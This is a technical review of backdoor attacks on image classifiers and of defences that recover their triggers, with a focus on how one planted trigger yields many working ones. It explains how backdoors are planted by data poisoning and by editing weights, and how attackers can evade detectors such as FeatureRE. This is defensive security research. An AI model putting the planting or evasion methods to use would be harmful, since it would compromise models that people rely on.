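# Recovering the full distribution of backdoor triggers in neural networks

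## Backdoors, triggers and what the defender knows

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input has a certain pattern or change, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network behaves normally. For example, an image classifier with a backdoor can classify thousands of test photographs correctly but assign any photograph that contains a small patch with the right colours to a class the attacker chose, called the target class. Some papers call backdoors "trojans". Defenders often try to reconstruct the trigger from the network itself, which is called trigger inversion. But a network trained on one trigger usually responds to many other patterns as well, so some researchers have tried to recover the whole range of working patterns instead of a single one.

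Research on the problem grew quickly after *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considered a user who pays an outside company to train a network or downloads one that a stranger has trained. The user accepts the network if its accuracy on held-back images is high enough. Gu and his co-authors built a traffic-sign detector that would pass this check. Its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained detector, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the image contained a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The accuracy check cannot detect this behavior because the held-back images contain no triggers.

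### Planting a backdoor by data poisoning

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means putting altered examples into the training set. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) give a small example in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*. They began with a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, that already labelled 95.0% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. To plant the backdoor, they trained it for ten more passes through the 50,000 training images. In 1% of cases, or about 500 images per pass, they stamped a 3×3 patch (9 of the image's 1,024 pixels) over a random spot and changed the label to class 0, aeroplanes. About 450 of those 500 labels were wrong, since a tenth of the photographs already show aeroplanes.

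In symbols, let *m* be an image, *y* its correct label, *P* the network and *D* the training set. The trigger *x* is a list of 27 numbers, the red, green and blue values of nine pixels. *Apply*(*m*, *x*) is the rule for putting the trigger on an image, here by overwriting a 3×3 block at a random position. The target class is *c* and the poison rate, the share of training examples that the attacker alters, is *r*. The attacker trains the network to minimise

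$$
\text{loss}=\sum_{(m,y)\in D}
\begin{cases}
L\big(P(\text{Apply}(m,x)),\,c\big) & \text{with probability } r\\
L\big(P(m),\,y\big) & \text{with probability } 1-r
\end{cases}
$$

where *L* is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the stated label. In the example *c* = 0 and *r* = 0.01.

The lower line is ordinary training, and it makes up 99% of the total, which is why the network stays accurate on clean images. The upper line is small, but a network that ignores the patch cannot reduce it, because the patched photographs show cats, ships, trucks and so on, and the patch is the only visible thing they share. Training therefore pushes the network to classify by content when the patch is absent and by the patch when it is present. These two goals hardly conflict, because clean photographs almost never contain the patch, and Qiao and his co-authors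 found no loss of accuracy on clean data in any of their attacks. The formula rewards the answer "aeroplane" when *x* is present, but it doesn't penalise the same answer for other patches.

Gu and colleagues pointed out that the user normally fixes the network's architecture, so an attacker generally cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and override the first. The same weights have to perform the original task and detect the trigger. In their handwritten-digit classifiers, they found first-layer filters that served only to recognise the trigger. They found no such filters in their traffic-sign detector, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active if and only if the trigger was in the image.

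The standard measure of a trigger's strength is the attack success rate, or ASR. Qiao and colleagues define it as the share of inputs from outside the target class that the network assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger:

$$
\text{ASR}(x)=\Pr_{(m,y):\,y\neq c}\big[\,P \text{ assigns } \text{Apply}(m,x) \text{ to class } c\,\big]
$$

Their attacks had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 98.7% over the 51 patches they tried, with a separate backdoored network for each patch. Anyone who has the network and some images can compute the ASR of any patch, including patches the attacker never used, and every method for finding triggers depends on this.

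Papers define ASR slightly differently, which can make comparisons between their numbers misleading. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) counts all stamped test images, including aeroplanes. Under that definition, a patch with no effect scores about 10% on CIFAR-10, because the model assigns the aeroplanes to class 0 anyway. Under the definition of Qiao and colleagues, the same patch scores close to zero. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) applies triggers to clean CIFAR-10 models and reports an ASR of about 10%, which it treats as chance. An ASR of 10% after a defence may therefore mean that the trigger no longer works or that it still works on one image in ten, depending on the definition.

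A strong trigger can also have a low average ASR. The patch in the running example works on images of every class, which the survey calls class-agnostic. An attacker can also train a class-specific trigger, which acts only on trucks, for example. The evaluators of TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA, built many class-specific triggers, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The evaluators also put the trigger on training images of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the network learned to ignore it there. A trigger that sends every truck to class 0 and has no effect on other images has an ASR of only about 11% averaged over the nine classes other than class 0.

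### What the defender has and lacks

The defender in this line of work receives a finished model. Reese and his co-authors point out that organisations often take models from vendors or public repositories with little or no view of the data and process behind them. Qiao and colleagues assume this defender has the network's architecture and weights, a set of test images and the approximate size of the trigger.

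The weights matter most. With them, the defender can run any image through the network and calculate which direction to change each pixel to raise the output for a given class. The defender can then search for a trigger by optimisation instead of guessing.

The defender needs clean images as a background on which to try candidate patches, and later to repair the network. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, which searches for one trigger by optimisation, assumes that the defender has a set of correctly labelled samples, the trained network and the computing power to test or modify it. *Selective Amnesia* (2022), a paper on removing backdoors without knowing the trigger, defends the assumption of clean data by arguing that people who use a model tend to keep some for testing it. It also assumes that these images come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will meet in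 use. The number of images available to the defender varies considerably. *Selective Amnesia* refers to a small set, while Qiao and colleagues had the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and used 8,000 to search for triggers and retrain the network and 2,000 to measure the result.

Knowing the trigger's size makes the search much smaller. A defender who knows that the patch measures 3×3 pixels has to find 27 numbers, while one who knows nothing about the trigger has to consider changes to all 3,072 numbers in the image. Qiao and colleagues also kept the attacker's own *Apply* rule in their experiments, so their simulated defender in effect knew that the trigger overwrites a square block at a random position. They list the known size and the fixed shape as limitations of their implementation. A defender facing a real attack would have to guess both.

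The defender does not have the poisoned images and does not know the trigger, the target class, or whether the network has a backdoor. Because the target class is unknown, the defender has to repeat the search for each class, ten times for CIFAR-10 and a hundred times for CIFAR-100.

*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes nearly the opposite assumptions. Its defender controls the training process and holds the entire training set, but has no guarantee that any single image is clean and no separate clean set for comparison. The defender tries to find and remove the poisoned images before they do harm. Qiao and colleagues considered such training-stage defences the most effective of their day, but someone who has only the finished network cannot use them.

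### Triggers, adversarial examples and patterns that change with the input

An attacker can fool a classifier without a backdoor by using an adversarial example. This is an input with a small change, computed for that one input, that makes an honestly trained network misclassify it. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in software written without bad intent. A backdoor attacker picks the pattern first and then trains the network to respond to it, whereas an attacker using adversarial examples starts with a trained network and computes a change that fools it. A change computed for one photograph generally has no effect on another, as Wang and colleagues note, but the same backdoor trigger works on photographs the attacker has never seen.

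Backdoor triggers are not always easy to distinguish from adversarial perturbations. For many honestly trained networks, one can compute a universal adversarial patch, a single pattern that causes errors on most images. Gao and colleagues call it a "ghost" backdoor, because it behaves like a trigger although nobody planted it. They note that an attacker can choose a trigger freely, whereas the form of a universal patch depends on the network, and that triggers usually have a much higher ASR, especially when the attacker wants one particular class as the output. Size can also help distinguish the two, since adversarial patches tend to be large and vividly coloured, according to Qiao and colleagues, and a backdoor trigger can be a single pixel.

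These are all differences of degree, which made planted triggers hard to tell apart from adversarial weaknesses in practice. Reese and colleagues write that when a detector in the TrojAI programme found a patch that produced strong misclassification, either could be the cause, and that false alarms were a major problem throughout. The evaluators tried to make the distinction clearer by building test networks that were as accurate, and as robust against adversarial examples, as they reasonably could. A defender who receives a network from somebody else cannot assume it has either property.

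Triggers also differ in whether they stay the same across images. The 3×3 patch is universal, meaning that its 27 numbers are the same on every image, although its position varies. The Blend attack is also universal. It mixes a fixed picture *τ* faintly into each image *m* by the rule (1 − *α*)*m* + *α**τ*, where *α* is a small number, so pixels change by different amounts even though the added picture is always the same. Abad and colleagues contrast these with sample-specific triggers. Their two examples are WaNet, which warps the image slightly, so that the altered pixels depend on what the image shows, and Input-Aware, which uses a different pattern for each image.

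Trigger inversion searches a trigger space, the set of all patterns that the defender considers. In the running example, this is the set of all 3×3 colour patches. It contains the patch that Qiao and colleagues planted, but not a WaNet trigger, which is a rule for altering images and cannot be expressed as a fixed patch. A defender who searches among patches may still find one that activates a WaNet backdoor, but cannot expect to find the original trigger.

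### Deciding whether there is a backdoor, and removing it

Wang and colleagues split the defender's work into detecting the backdoor, identifying its trigger and making it harmless. Identifying the trigger is mostly a means to the other two, which need separate measures of success. Detection gives a yes-or-no verdict on a network, so *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) compares detection methods by the share of backdoored networks they flag and the share of clean ones they pass. It compares removal methods by the remaining ASR and the accuracy of the repaired network.

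Wang and colleagues argue that removal is needed as well as detection because discarding a suspect network is often impractical. The user may have an uncommon task for which no other supplier exists, or may have only the infected network and some validation data, which makes training a new one impossible. Another option is to repair every network without checking it first. Reese and colleagues describe the drawbacks of relying on detection and of repairing everything. A detector will sometimes pass a network that has a backdoor. Repair always loses some accuracy on clean inputs, with no benefit if the network was clean, and does not guarantee that the backdoor is gone. They list complete removal among the problems that the TrojAI programme left unsolved.

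Detection also requires less of a recovered trigger than removal does. In principle, a defender can show that a network has a backdoor by finding one pattern with a suspiciously high ASR, even if the attacker never used it, provided the defender can rule out an ordinary adversarial weakness. Removal has to disable every pattern that activates the backdoor. The usual method is unlearning, in which the defender stamps the recovered trigger on clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the network a little further until the trigger loses its effect. This weakens the stamped pattern, but it may not disable the attacker's original trigger or other patterns that activate the same backdoor, depending on how well the correction generalizes to them.

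Retraining a network on one recovered trigger may not disable the others. When Qiao and colleagues repeated the search for a single trigger on the same backdoored network, they got very different patterns from run to run. Retraining on one of these patterns sometimes worked almost as well as retraining on the original trigger, but in the worst run the original trigger still succeeded about half the time. Abad and colleagues conclude from later experiments that any activating pattern is enough to detect a backdoor, but that neutralising one trigger leaves others working. However, their alternative triggers are computed separately for each image, which makes them similar to adversarial examples, so their result does not directly apply to a fixed patch. For a fixed patch, it is still unclear whether one recovered pattern is enough to detect a backdoor or to remove it.

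## Finding a single trigger by optimisation

Many methods for finding a trigger follow Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest single change that makes the network assign every image to that class. A backdoor makes this change smaller. In the network with the aeroplane backdoor, the smallest change that moves every image into class 0 is no larger than the patch. The truck class has no backdoor, so moving every image into it requires altering many more pixels.

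### The Neural Cleanse objective

The search has two unknowns. The mask *k* holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and the pattern *t* holds one colour for each pixel. Neural Cleanse stamps them on an image *m* pixel by pixel:

$$
\text{Apply}(m;k,t)_{ij}=(1-k_{ij})\,m_{ij}+k_{ij}\,t_{ij}
$$

The pattern's colour replaces the image's where the mask is 1, the image is unchanged where the mask is 0, and the two colours mix at values in between. Earlier attackers used only 0 and 1, but the search needs intermediate values because it improves the mask in many small steps.

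For a candidate target class *c*, the defender looks for the mask and pattern that solve

$$
\min_{k,\,t}\; L\big(P(\text{Apply}(m;k,t)),\,c\big)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}k_{ij}\qquad\text{for } m\in S
$$

Here *S* is the defender's set of clean images, and *P* and *L* are the network and the cross-entropy, as in the attacker's formula. The sum over the mask is roughly the number of pixels that the trigger replaces, and *λ* is the penalty per pixel. When *λ* is low, the optimisation tends to produce a large trigger that nearly always works. Raising *λ* tends to shrink the trigger, which may then fail more often.

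The search starts with a mask and pattern, usually random, and stamps them on a batch of clean images. It calculates how changing each number in *k* and *t* would affect the total, adjusts them all slightly to lower it, and repeats this until the total settles. Wang and colleagues adjust *λ* during the search so that the network assigns more than 99% of the stamped images to *c*. They repeat the search for each class. For a face recogniser that distinguishes 1,283 people, this took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the rest, it is the suspected target.

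The defender does not know the trigger's size, so the penalty on mask size assumes that the trigger covers few pixels. The Blend attack breaks this assumption because it mixes a faint picture into the whole image. The stamping formula can express Blend exactly by setting every mask value to *α*, but with *α* = 0.1 the mask values add up to about 102, against 9 for a 3×3 patch. The formula also assumes that the trigger has the same place and colours on every image, which rules out WaNet's warps. Even with plain white squares, Wang and colleagues could only detect triggers that covered up to 39% of the image in the face recogniser and up to 18% in a classifier of handwritten digits.

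### Why repeated searches give different patterns

Many combinations of mask and pattern can make the total low. The search moves downhill from its starting point and stops at a local optimum, where no small change improves the result, even if a very different pattern would do as well or better. It therefore returns a point estimate. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in a traffic-sign classifier, at nine positions but all with the same target class, one run found only one of them. A single planted trigger can also lead to many possible results. Qiao and colleagues stamped their 3×3 patch at random positions, and a 32×32 image has 900 of these. If the network responds to the patch at all of them, a search with a fixed mask can end at any one.

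The random start can also lead the search to something other than a trigger. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Universal Soldier* that the search may settle on a natural feature of the target class, such as the wings of an aeroplane, because such features also push images towards that class. They add that methods of this type optimise only the mask and leave the pattern near its random starting point. The objective in fact covers both, but they show an example in which the search barely changed the starting pattern. This may be because the stamping formula scales each pixel's colour by its mask value, so once the penalty has pushed that value close to zero, changing the colour has little effect on the stamped image.

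Xu and colleagues replace the random start with a universal adversarial perturbation. They build it by going through a few hundred clean images and, whenever the network does not yet assign one to *c*, adding the smallest change to the perturbation that makes it do so. Once the perturbation works on 60% of the images, they refine it into a mask and a pattern. In tests on 100 CIFAR-10 networks with small fixed patches, this method flagged 98, compared with 93 for Neural Cleanse. On 15 networks with the Input-Aware attack, whose trigger differs from image to image, it flagged all 15 and Neural Cleanse flagged none. However, the new method also adds a term to the objective that favours stamped images that resemble the originals, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the new start.

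The penalty per pixel, *λ*, also affects which pattern the search finds. Suppose one pattern covers 9 pixels and leaves an average cross-entropy of 0.10, while another covers 12 pixels and leaves 0.02. The larger pattern has the lower total loss if *λ* is below about 0.027, and the smaller pattern does if *λ* is above that. Since Neural Cleanse changes *λ* during the search, the better pattern can change partway through, when the search may already be too close to one to reach the other. Wang and colleagues report that detection was not sensitive to the 99% threshold used to adjust *λ*, but the recovered pattern could still vary.

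Finally, the result depends on the images in *S*, because the pattern only has to work on those. Wang and colleagues repeated their search with half of the test images instead of the training set and reached the same verdict on every network. The choice of classes in *S* matters more. If a trigger acts only on trucks, a search over images of all classes looks for a pattern that the attacker never planted. Wang and colleagues found such a backdoor in a digit classifier by running a separate search for each pair of source and target class, using only images of the source class. This multiplies the number of searches by roughly the number of classes.

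### Working triggers that differ from the original

A search can find a trigger that activates the backdoor but differs from the one the attacker used. Wang and colleagues compared original and recovered triggers in six networks. They backdoored four of them by data poisoning, with a white square as the trigger. The other two came from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, which uses a trigger designed to excite particular neurons and ties those neurons to the target class. All six recovered triggers had an ASR above 97.5%. In the table, size is the sum of the mask. Overlap compares the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that matter most to each trigger, and a value of 1 means the two sets are identical.

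| Network | Original size | Recovered size | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the four poisoned networks, the recovered trigger was in the same corner as the original and looked roughly like it, but some pixels were missing or the wrong colour. Wang and colleagues explain that the network may not have learned the square's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty removes any pixel the backdoor does not need. In the two Trojan Attack networks, the recovered patterns were in a different part of the image, looked nothing like the originals and were about eleven and six times smaller. Wang and colleagues think that the attack disturbs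 neurons besides the chosen ones, so that a wider range of patterns works, and that the search picks the smallest.

This mismatch matters to a defender who wants to recognise the attacker's inputs. Wang and colleagues built a filter that rejects any image that strongly excites the neurons associated with the recovered trigger. When set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of the images with the original trigger in the poisoned networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan Attack networks.

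### Searches that find no working trigger

In other cases, the recovered pattern does not activate the backdoor at all. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) trained eight face recognisers with backdoors triggered by changes to the face itself. Four responded to filters from the photo app FaceApp that made a person look older or younger, or added make-up or a smile. These filters altered between 78% and 88% of the image. The other four responded to natural expressions (a smile, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes or a slightly open mouth). At the higher of two poison rates, the original triggers had ASRs between 60% and 95%.

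Neural Cleanse identified the wrong target class for seven of the eight networks. Sarkar and colleagues then checked the pattern it had recovered for each network's true target class, in case only the choice of class was wrong. These patterns looked like random noise. Their ASR was 0% on five networks, 10% on two and 50% on the network with narrowed eyes, all far below the 99% that the search is meant to reach.

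Four of the five zeros are less informative than they look because they come from the filter backdoors, which were class-specific. Each of these made one person's photographs pass as another's, while Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on everybody. The four expression backdoors did work on everybody, so they are a fairer test. The search failed on them too, with ASRs of 0%, 10%, 10% and 50%, although the test sets for these networks were small, with 50 ordinary images and 10 that showed the trigger.

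Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, kept simple patches as triggers but planted the backdoor by directly editing the weights of an honestly trained network. They first looked for neurons that they could switch off without losing accuracy. They then strengthened the weights that make these neurons respond to the trigger, and connected the neurons to the target class. The backdoors had ASRs of at least 96% and lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points.

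To see whether a defender could recover the triggers by a method other than Neural Cleanse, they computed adversarial changes for 16 test images, cut 4×4 patches from the results and stamped these on the whole test set. On fully connected networks, the simplest type they used, patches from poisoned networks had ASRs of 44% to 97%, while patches from handcrafted ones had only 13% to 19%. These ASRs include images of the target class, so chance is about 10% on CIFAR-10. The difference was smaller on convolutional networks, the usual type for images. For photographs of house numbers, the ASRs were 44% to 47% for poisoned networks and 20% to 23% for handcrafted ones. For CIFAR-10, they were 14% to 18% for poisoned networks and 15% to 16% for handcrafted ones, so the method failed on poisoned networks as well.

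Hong and colleagues suggest that data poisoning creates a large region of low loss, which a search for a trigger finds easily, while editing the weights creates a narrow one that the search tends to miss. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They measured how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, whereas a trigger search changes the image and keeps the weights fixed.

Hong and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on handcrafted digit classifiers, five times per network. It flagged them at most 10% of the time when the trigger was a checkerboard larger than 12×12 pixels. Such a trigger covers more than 18% of a 28×28 image, the limit that Wang and colleagues had found for poisoned digit classifiers, so the trigger's size may be enough to explain this result without the handcrafting. Neural Cleanse never detected an 8×8 checkerboard after Hong and colleagues lowered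 its ASR to 93%. A search that requires an ASR of 99% cannot accept a trigger that works 93% of the time, and has to add pixels until the mask is no longer unusually small.

### Searching among internal features

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that the trigger is a small fixed patch. Its method, FeatureRE, looks for the trigger in the network's features, the numbers that the last convolutional layer outputs for classification. Wang and colleagues trained networks with six different attacks and found that, under each attack, triggered images drive a small group of neurons in this layer to similar values. A warp, for example, changes different pixels in each photograph but affects these neurons in much the same way. The features of triggered images therefore lie close to a hyperplane, a flat region of feature space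 in which a few coordinates are fixed and the others can vary.

The method splits the network *P* into a part *A* that turns an image into features, *a* = *A*(*m*), and a part *B* that turns features into a class. The mask *k* now selects neurons instead of pixels. In place of a patch, the defender trains a second network *F*, which takes a clean image and returns an altered one. The search solves

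$$
\min_{F,\,k}\; L\big(B((1-k)\odot a+k\odot t),\,c\big),\qquad t=\operatorname*{mean}_{m\in S}\; k\odot A(F(m))
$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This is the stamping rule of Neural Cleanse applied to features, with the values to stamp taken from the images that *F* produces. Three limits apply. *F* may change each image only slightly, the selected features must be nearly equal across the altered images, and the mask may cover only a small share of the features, 5% by default. If the stamped features send more than 80% of images to *c*, FeatureRE reports a backdoor.

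Wang, Mei and colleagues tested FeatureRE on groups of 40 CIFAR-10 networks, half of them with a backdoor, using ten clean images per class. It judged 37 of 40 correctly when the attack was WaNet and 38 when it was Input-Aware. K-Arm, a method that searches for fixed patches, judged all 40 correctly when the trigger was a patch, but only 29 with WaNet and 22 with Input-Aware. Labelling every network clean would be correct for 20. FeatureRE's accuracy fell considerably with fewer than ten images per class, and Wang, Mei and colleagues suspect that the search overfits to so few images.

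FeatureRE still assumes a small trigger, but in a different sense. *F* must change the image only slightly, and the backdoor must occupy few features. Each search also returns only a point estimate, consisting of one *F* and one mask. The 80% test uses the stamped features, not the images *F* produces, so a positive result does not guarantee that the defender has found an image change that activates the backdoor.

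An attacker who knows the method can train the network so that the trigger's features depend on the rest of the image. When Wang, Mei and colleagues tried this, detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. But this also lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4% and the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 93.7%.

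## Why one planted trigger produces many working triggers

Qiao and colleagues searched one backdoored network repeatedly and found very different patches that triggered the backdoor. They describe these patches as a continuous set, in which working patches vary gradually from one to the next. Many had a higher attack success rate than the patch they had planted. They concluded that the network generalises its trigger while it learns the backdoor, so the planted patch is only one member of a much larger set of working triggers.

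This set can include patterns that look nothing like the original. When the planted trigger was a black-and-white checkerboard, the network also responded to the same checkerboard with black and white swapped, and to transitional patterns between the two. Qiao and colleagues found this by training a generator to produce working patches and plotting 2,000 of its outputs. The evidence is weaker for the transitional patterns. A generator's output varies continuously with its input noise, so one that produces both checkerboards must also produce patterns in between. Training penalises patches that fail, but the paper gives no separate ASR for the transitional ones.

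The inverted pattern may work because swapping the colours of a checkerboard has the same effect as moving it sideways by one pixel, although nobody has tested this explanation on these networks. A filter that responds to the original pattern will match six of the nine pixels in the inverted patch when it is shifted one pixel to the side. The attack also stamped the patch at random positions, so the network had to learn to recognise it anywhere in the image.

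Ordinary adversarial patches probably don't explain these results. Qiao and colleagues ran the same search for all ten classes on each of their 51 backdoored networks. Patches for the true target class had an average ASR above 94.3%, while those for the other nine classes stayed below 5.8%. A nine-pixel patch is evidently too small to make a network assign photographs to a class that has no backdoor.

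### Larger patches and a test on clean networks

In *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) found alternative triggers on larger photographs. They computed large adversarial changes for a smoothed version of each network, which returns the network's most common answer over many noisy copies of an image. In backdoored networks, these changes often contained conspicuous blotches of colour. A person picked a blotch and used its colour, or the cropped region itself, as a new 30×30 trigger.

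One of their networks sorted ImageNet photographs into five classes, and its original trigger had an ASR of 72.6%. Two of the new patches looked very different from that trigger but reached 89.2% and 85.8%. A second network, with two classes, had a black-and-white trigger with an ASR of 75.8%, and two noisy patches that did not visibly resemble it reached 88.6% and 83.0%. The test sets had only 200 images for the five-class network and 50 for the two-class one. Still, each patch came from a single altered image and worked on most of the other images.

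Sun and colleagues also tested such patches on clean networks. In a user study with networks from the TrojAI programme, the patches that participants built with this method had an ASR of 97% on backdoored networks and 6% on clean ones. The participants chose the patches by eye and did not optimise them, so a stronger patch might exist for the clean networks.

The way Sun and colleagues built some of these networks also suggests how alternative triggers arise. For the five-class network, they took a network already trained to classify photographs and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned images. The last layer could therefore detect the trigger only through features that the earlier layers had learned before the poisoning. Any other patch that excites those features in a similar way can also activate the backdoor.

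### How a detector can accept patterns it never saw

A made-up example with four grey pixels shows how this can happen. Each pixel has a value from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and the trigger is (0.6, −0.6, 0.6, −0.6). Suppose training has produced a detector that multiplies the four values by the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, adds the products, and answers "aeroplane" if the sum is above 2.

| Patch | Sum | Works? |
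|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.6, 0.6, −0.6), the original | 2.4 | yes |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 4.0 | yes |
| (1, −1, 0.1, 0) | 2.1 | yes |
| (0, −0.1, 1, −1) | 2.1 | yes |
| (−0.6, 0.6, −0.6, 0.6), the inverse | −2.4 | no |

The second patch activates the detector more strongly than the original because it has more contrast. This is one way a recovered trigger can have a higher ASR than the planted one. The third and fourth patches have almost nothing in common, since one uses the left half of the pattern and the other the right half. The attacker's loss does not penalise either of them.

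This detector rejects the inverted pattern, so it cannot account for the checkerboard case. A real network passes the patch through many layers and can respond the same way to several pixel arrangements, so its working triggers can differ more from one another than those in the table.

### The backdoor direction

Abad and colleagues, in their paper of March 2026, look for what the working triggers have in common in the network's features. As before, let *A*(*m*) be the features of image *m*. Here they are the 512 numbers that a ResNet-18 computes just before its final classification layer. The backdoor direction *d* is the average change that the original trigger *x* makes to these features, scaled to length 1:

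$$
d=\frac{\bar a_x-\bar a}{\lVert \bar a_x-\bar a\rVert},\qquad
\bar a_x=\operatorname*{mean}_{m}A(\text{Apply}(m,x)),\quad
\bar a=\operatorname*{mean}_{m}A(m)
$$

To test whether this direction matters, Abad and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 images and a network with a fixed-patch backdoor, then moved the images' features along *d* without changing the images. At the start, the network gave the target class an average probability of about 7%. This rose to about 90% when the features had moved 60% as far as the trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. It was still nearly 100% at 150% of that distance.

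So a shift along *d* is enough to produce the attacker's output, regardless of which pixels cause the shift. However, the test does not show that *d* is specific to the backdoor. Moving the features towards those of a typical aeroplane would presumably also raise the probability of "aeroplane", and Abad and colleagues report no comparison with such a direction.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from 33 backdoored vision transformers, which cut an image into squares and process them as a sequence. The researchers computed the same difference of averages at each layer. When they added the difference to the internal activations of clean images, the networks classified 93.7% of them as the target class. Subtracting it from the activations of triggered images raised the share classified correctly from 2.1% to 53.8%.

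Karayalçin and colleagues also removed the direction from the weights, so that the layers could no longer produce output along it. The average ASR of the original triggers fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main exception was the Blend attack on CIFAR-100. In most of these networks, therefore, the original trigger needs this direction to work. They did not test alternative triggers after removing it. If the alternative triggers also failed, that would be good evidence that they use the same backdoor as the original.

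### Does the existence of alternative triggers follow?

Abad and colleagues argue that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers. The original trigger moves the features of most images along *d*, into a region where the network outputs the target class. The network is also contractive, which means it maps inputs that are far apart to features that are close together. Many other changes to an image can therefore produce the same shift. They also assume that the backdoor is robust, so a triggered image stays in the region after a slight change.

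Robustness alone guarantees only that near copies of the planted trigger also work. Suppose a triggered image is still classified as the target class as long as no pixel value changes by more than some small amount. This gives infinitely many working triggers, but they may be impossible to tell apart by eye. Robustness could therefore explain a continuous set of patches around the planted one, but not a patch that looks completely different.

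Contraction must explain the rest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the feature layer has 512, so almost any image has at least 2,560 independent directions in which a tiny change barely affects the features. Following these directions could, in principle, lead far from the triggered image while keeping nearly the same features. But the result may no longer be a small alteration of the clean photograph, may require colours outside the permitted range, and may work only on that photograph.

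A 3×3 patch has only 27 numbers, fewer than the 512 features, so there may be no spare directions. Different patches can still work because they don't have to match exactly in all 512 features. They only have to shift the features enough for the target class to score highest. How different the patches can be depends on what the particular network has learned, so only experiments can show whether it has visibly distinct triggers.

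Some evidence also suggests that the triggers don't all work through the same route in the network. Neural Cleanse recovered working triggers from the two Trojan Attack networks, but these shared few important neurons with the original triggers in the second-to-last layer, close to where Abad and colleagues measured their direction.

### Searching along the direction

Abad and colleagues then searched for alternative triggers with a method they call the Feature-Guided Attack. It alters one image at a time and rewards changes for raising the probability of the target class and for moving the features along *d*. The method can show that other triggers exist, but a defender who does not know the original trigger could not run it, because *d* comes from that trigger.

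In the main experiments, the search could change each colour value by up to 32/255, about an eighth of the full range. The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks with a 10% poison rate. TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64×64 photographs. The last column comes from a plain targeted attack with the same limit that optimises only for the target class, regardless of *d*.

| Dataset | Planted backdoor | Original trigger, ASR | Guided search | Plain targeted attack |
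|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed patch | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 84.0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 60.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Input-Aware | 88.3% | 92.4% | 93.6% |
| TinyImageNet | Fixed patch | 99.6% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| TinyImageNet | Blend | 88.0% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| TinyImageNet | WaNet | 86.8% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| TinyImageNet | Input-Aware | 96.4% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

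The guided search often beat the original trigger but never beat the plain attack. The same was true in all four CIFAR-100 experiments with this architecture. Knowing the backdoor direction therefore did not make the target class easier to reach at this limit.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a plain targeted attack may find a shortcut unrelated to the backdoor. They say the guided search avoids this because it rewards movement along *d*, and they measured closer alignment with *d* for the guided search than for the plain attack. Elsewhere, they describe the two alignments as similar and take this as a sign that the backdoor region is large enough for both searches to end up in it.

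A high alignment may have a simpler cause. The final layer computes the score of each class as a weighted sum of the features. Let *w*<sub>c</sub> be the weights for the target class and *w*<sub>y</sub> those for the correct class. If a trigger changes the features by Δ*a*, the target's lead over the correct class changes by

$$
(w_c-w_y)\cdot\Delta a
$$

Any change that turns the answer from *y* into *c* must make this number large, whether it is the original trigger, an alternative trigger or an ordinary adversarial example. All of them must move the features partly in the same direction, so we should expect some alignment with *d* even if they share nothing else. An earlier layer would be a better place to test whether two patterns use the same backdoor.

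The more serious gap is that Abad and colleagues did not run a targeted attack on clean networks, in either their main experiments or the appendix. We therefore don't know how often per-image changes of up to 32/255 would make a network without a backdoor predict class 0. The chance-level ASR they report for clean networks shows only that those networks do not respond to the original triggers. Ordinary adversarial examples may well succeed at 32/255, which is four times the 8/255 limit the same paper uses for its standard untargeted attack. A success rate near 100% could therefore occur even if the backdoor made no difference.

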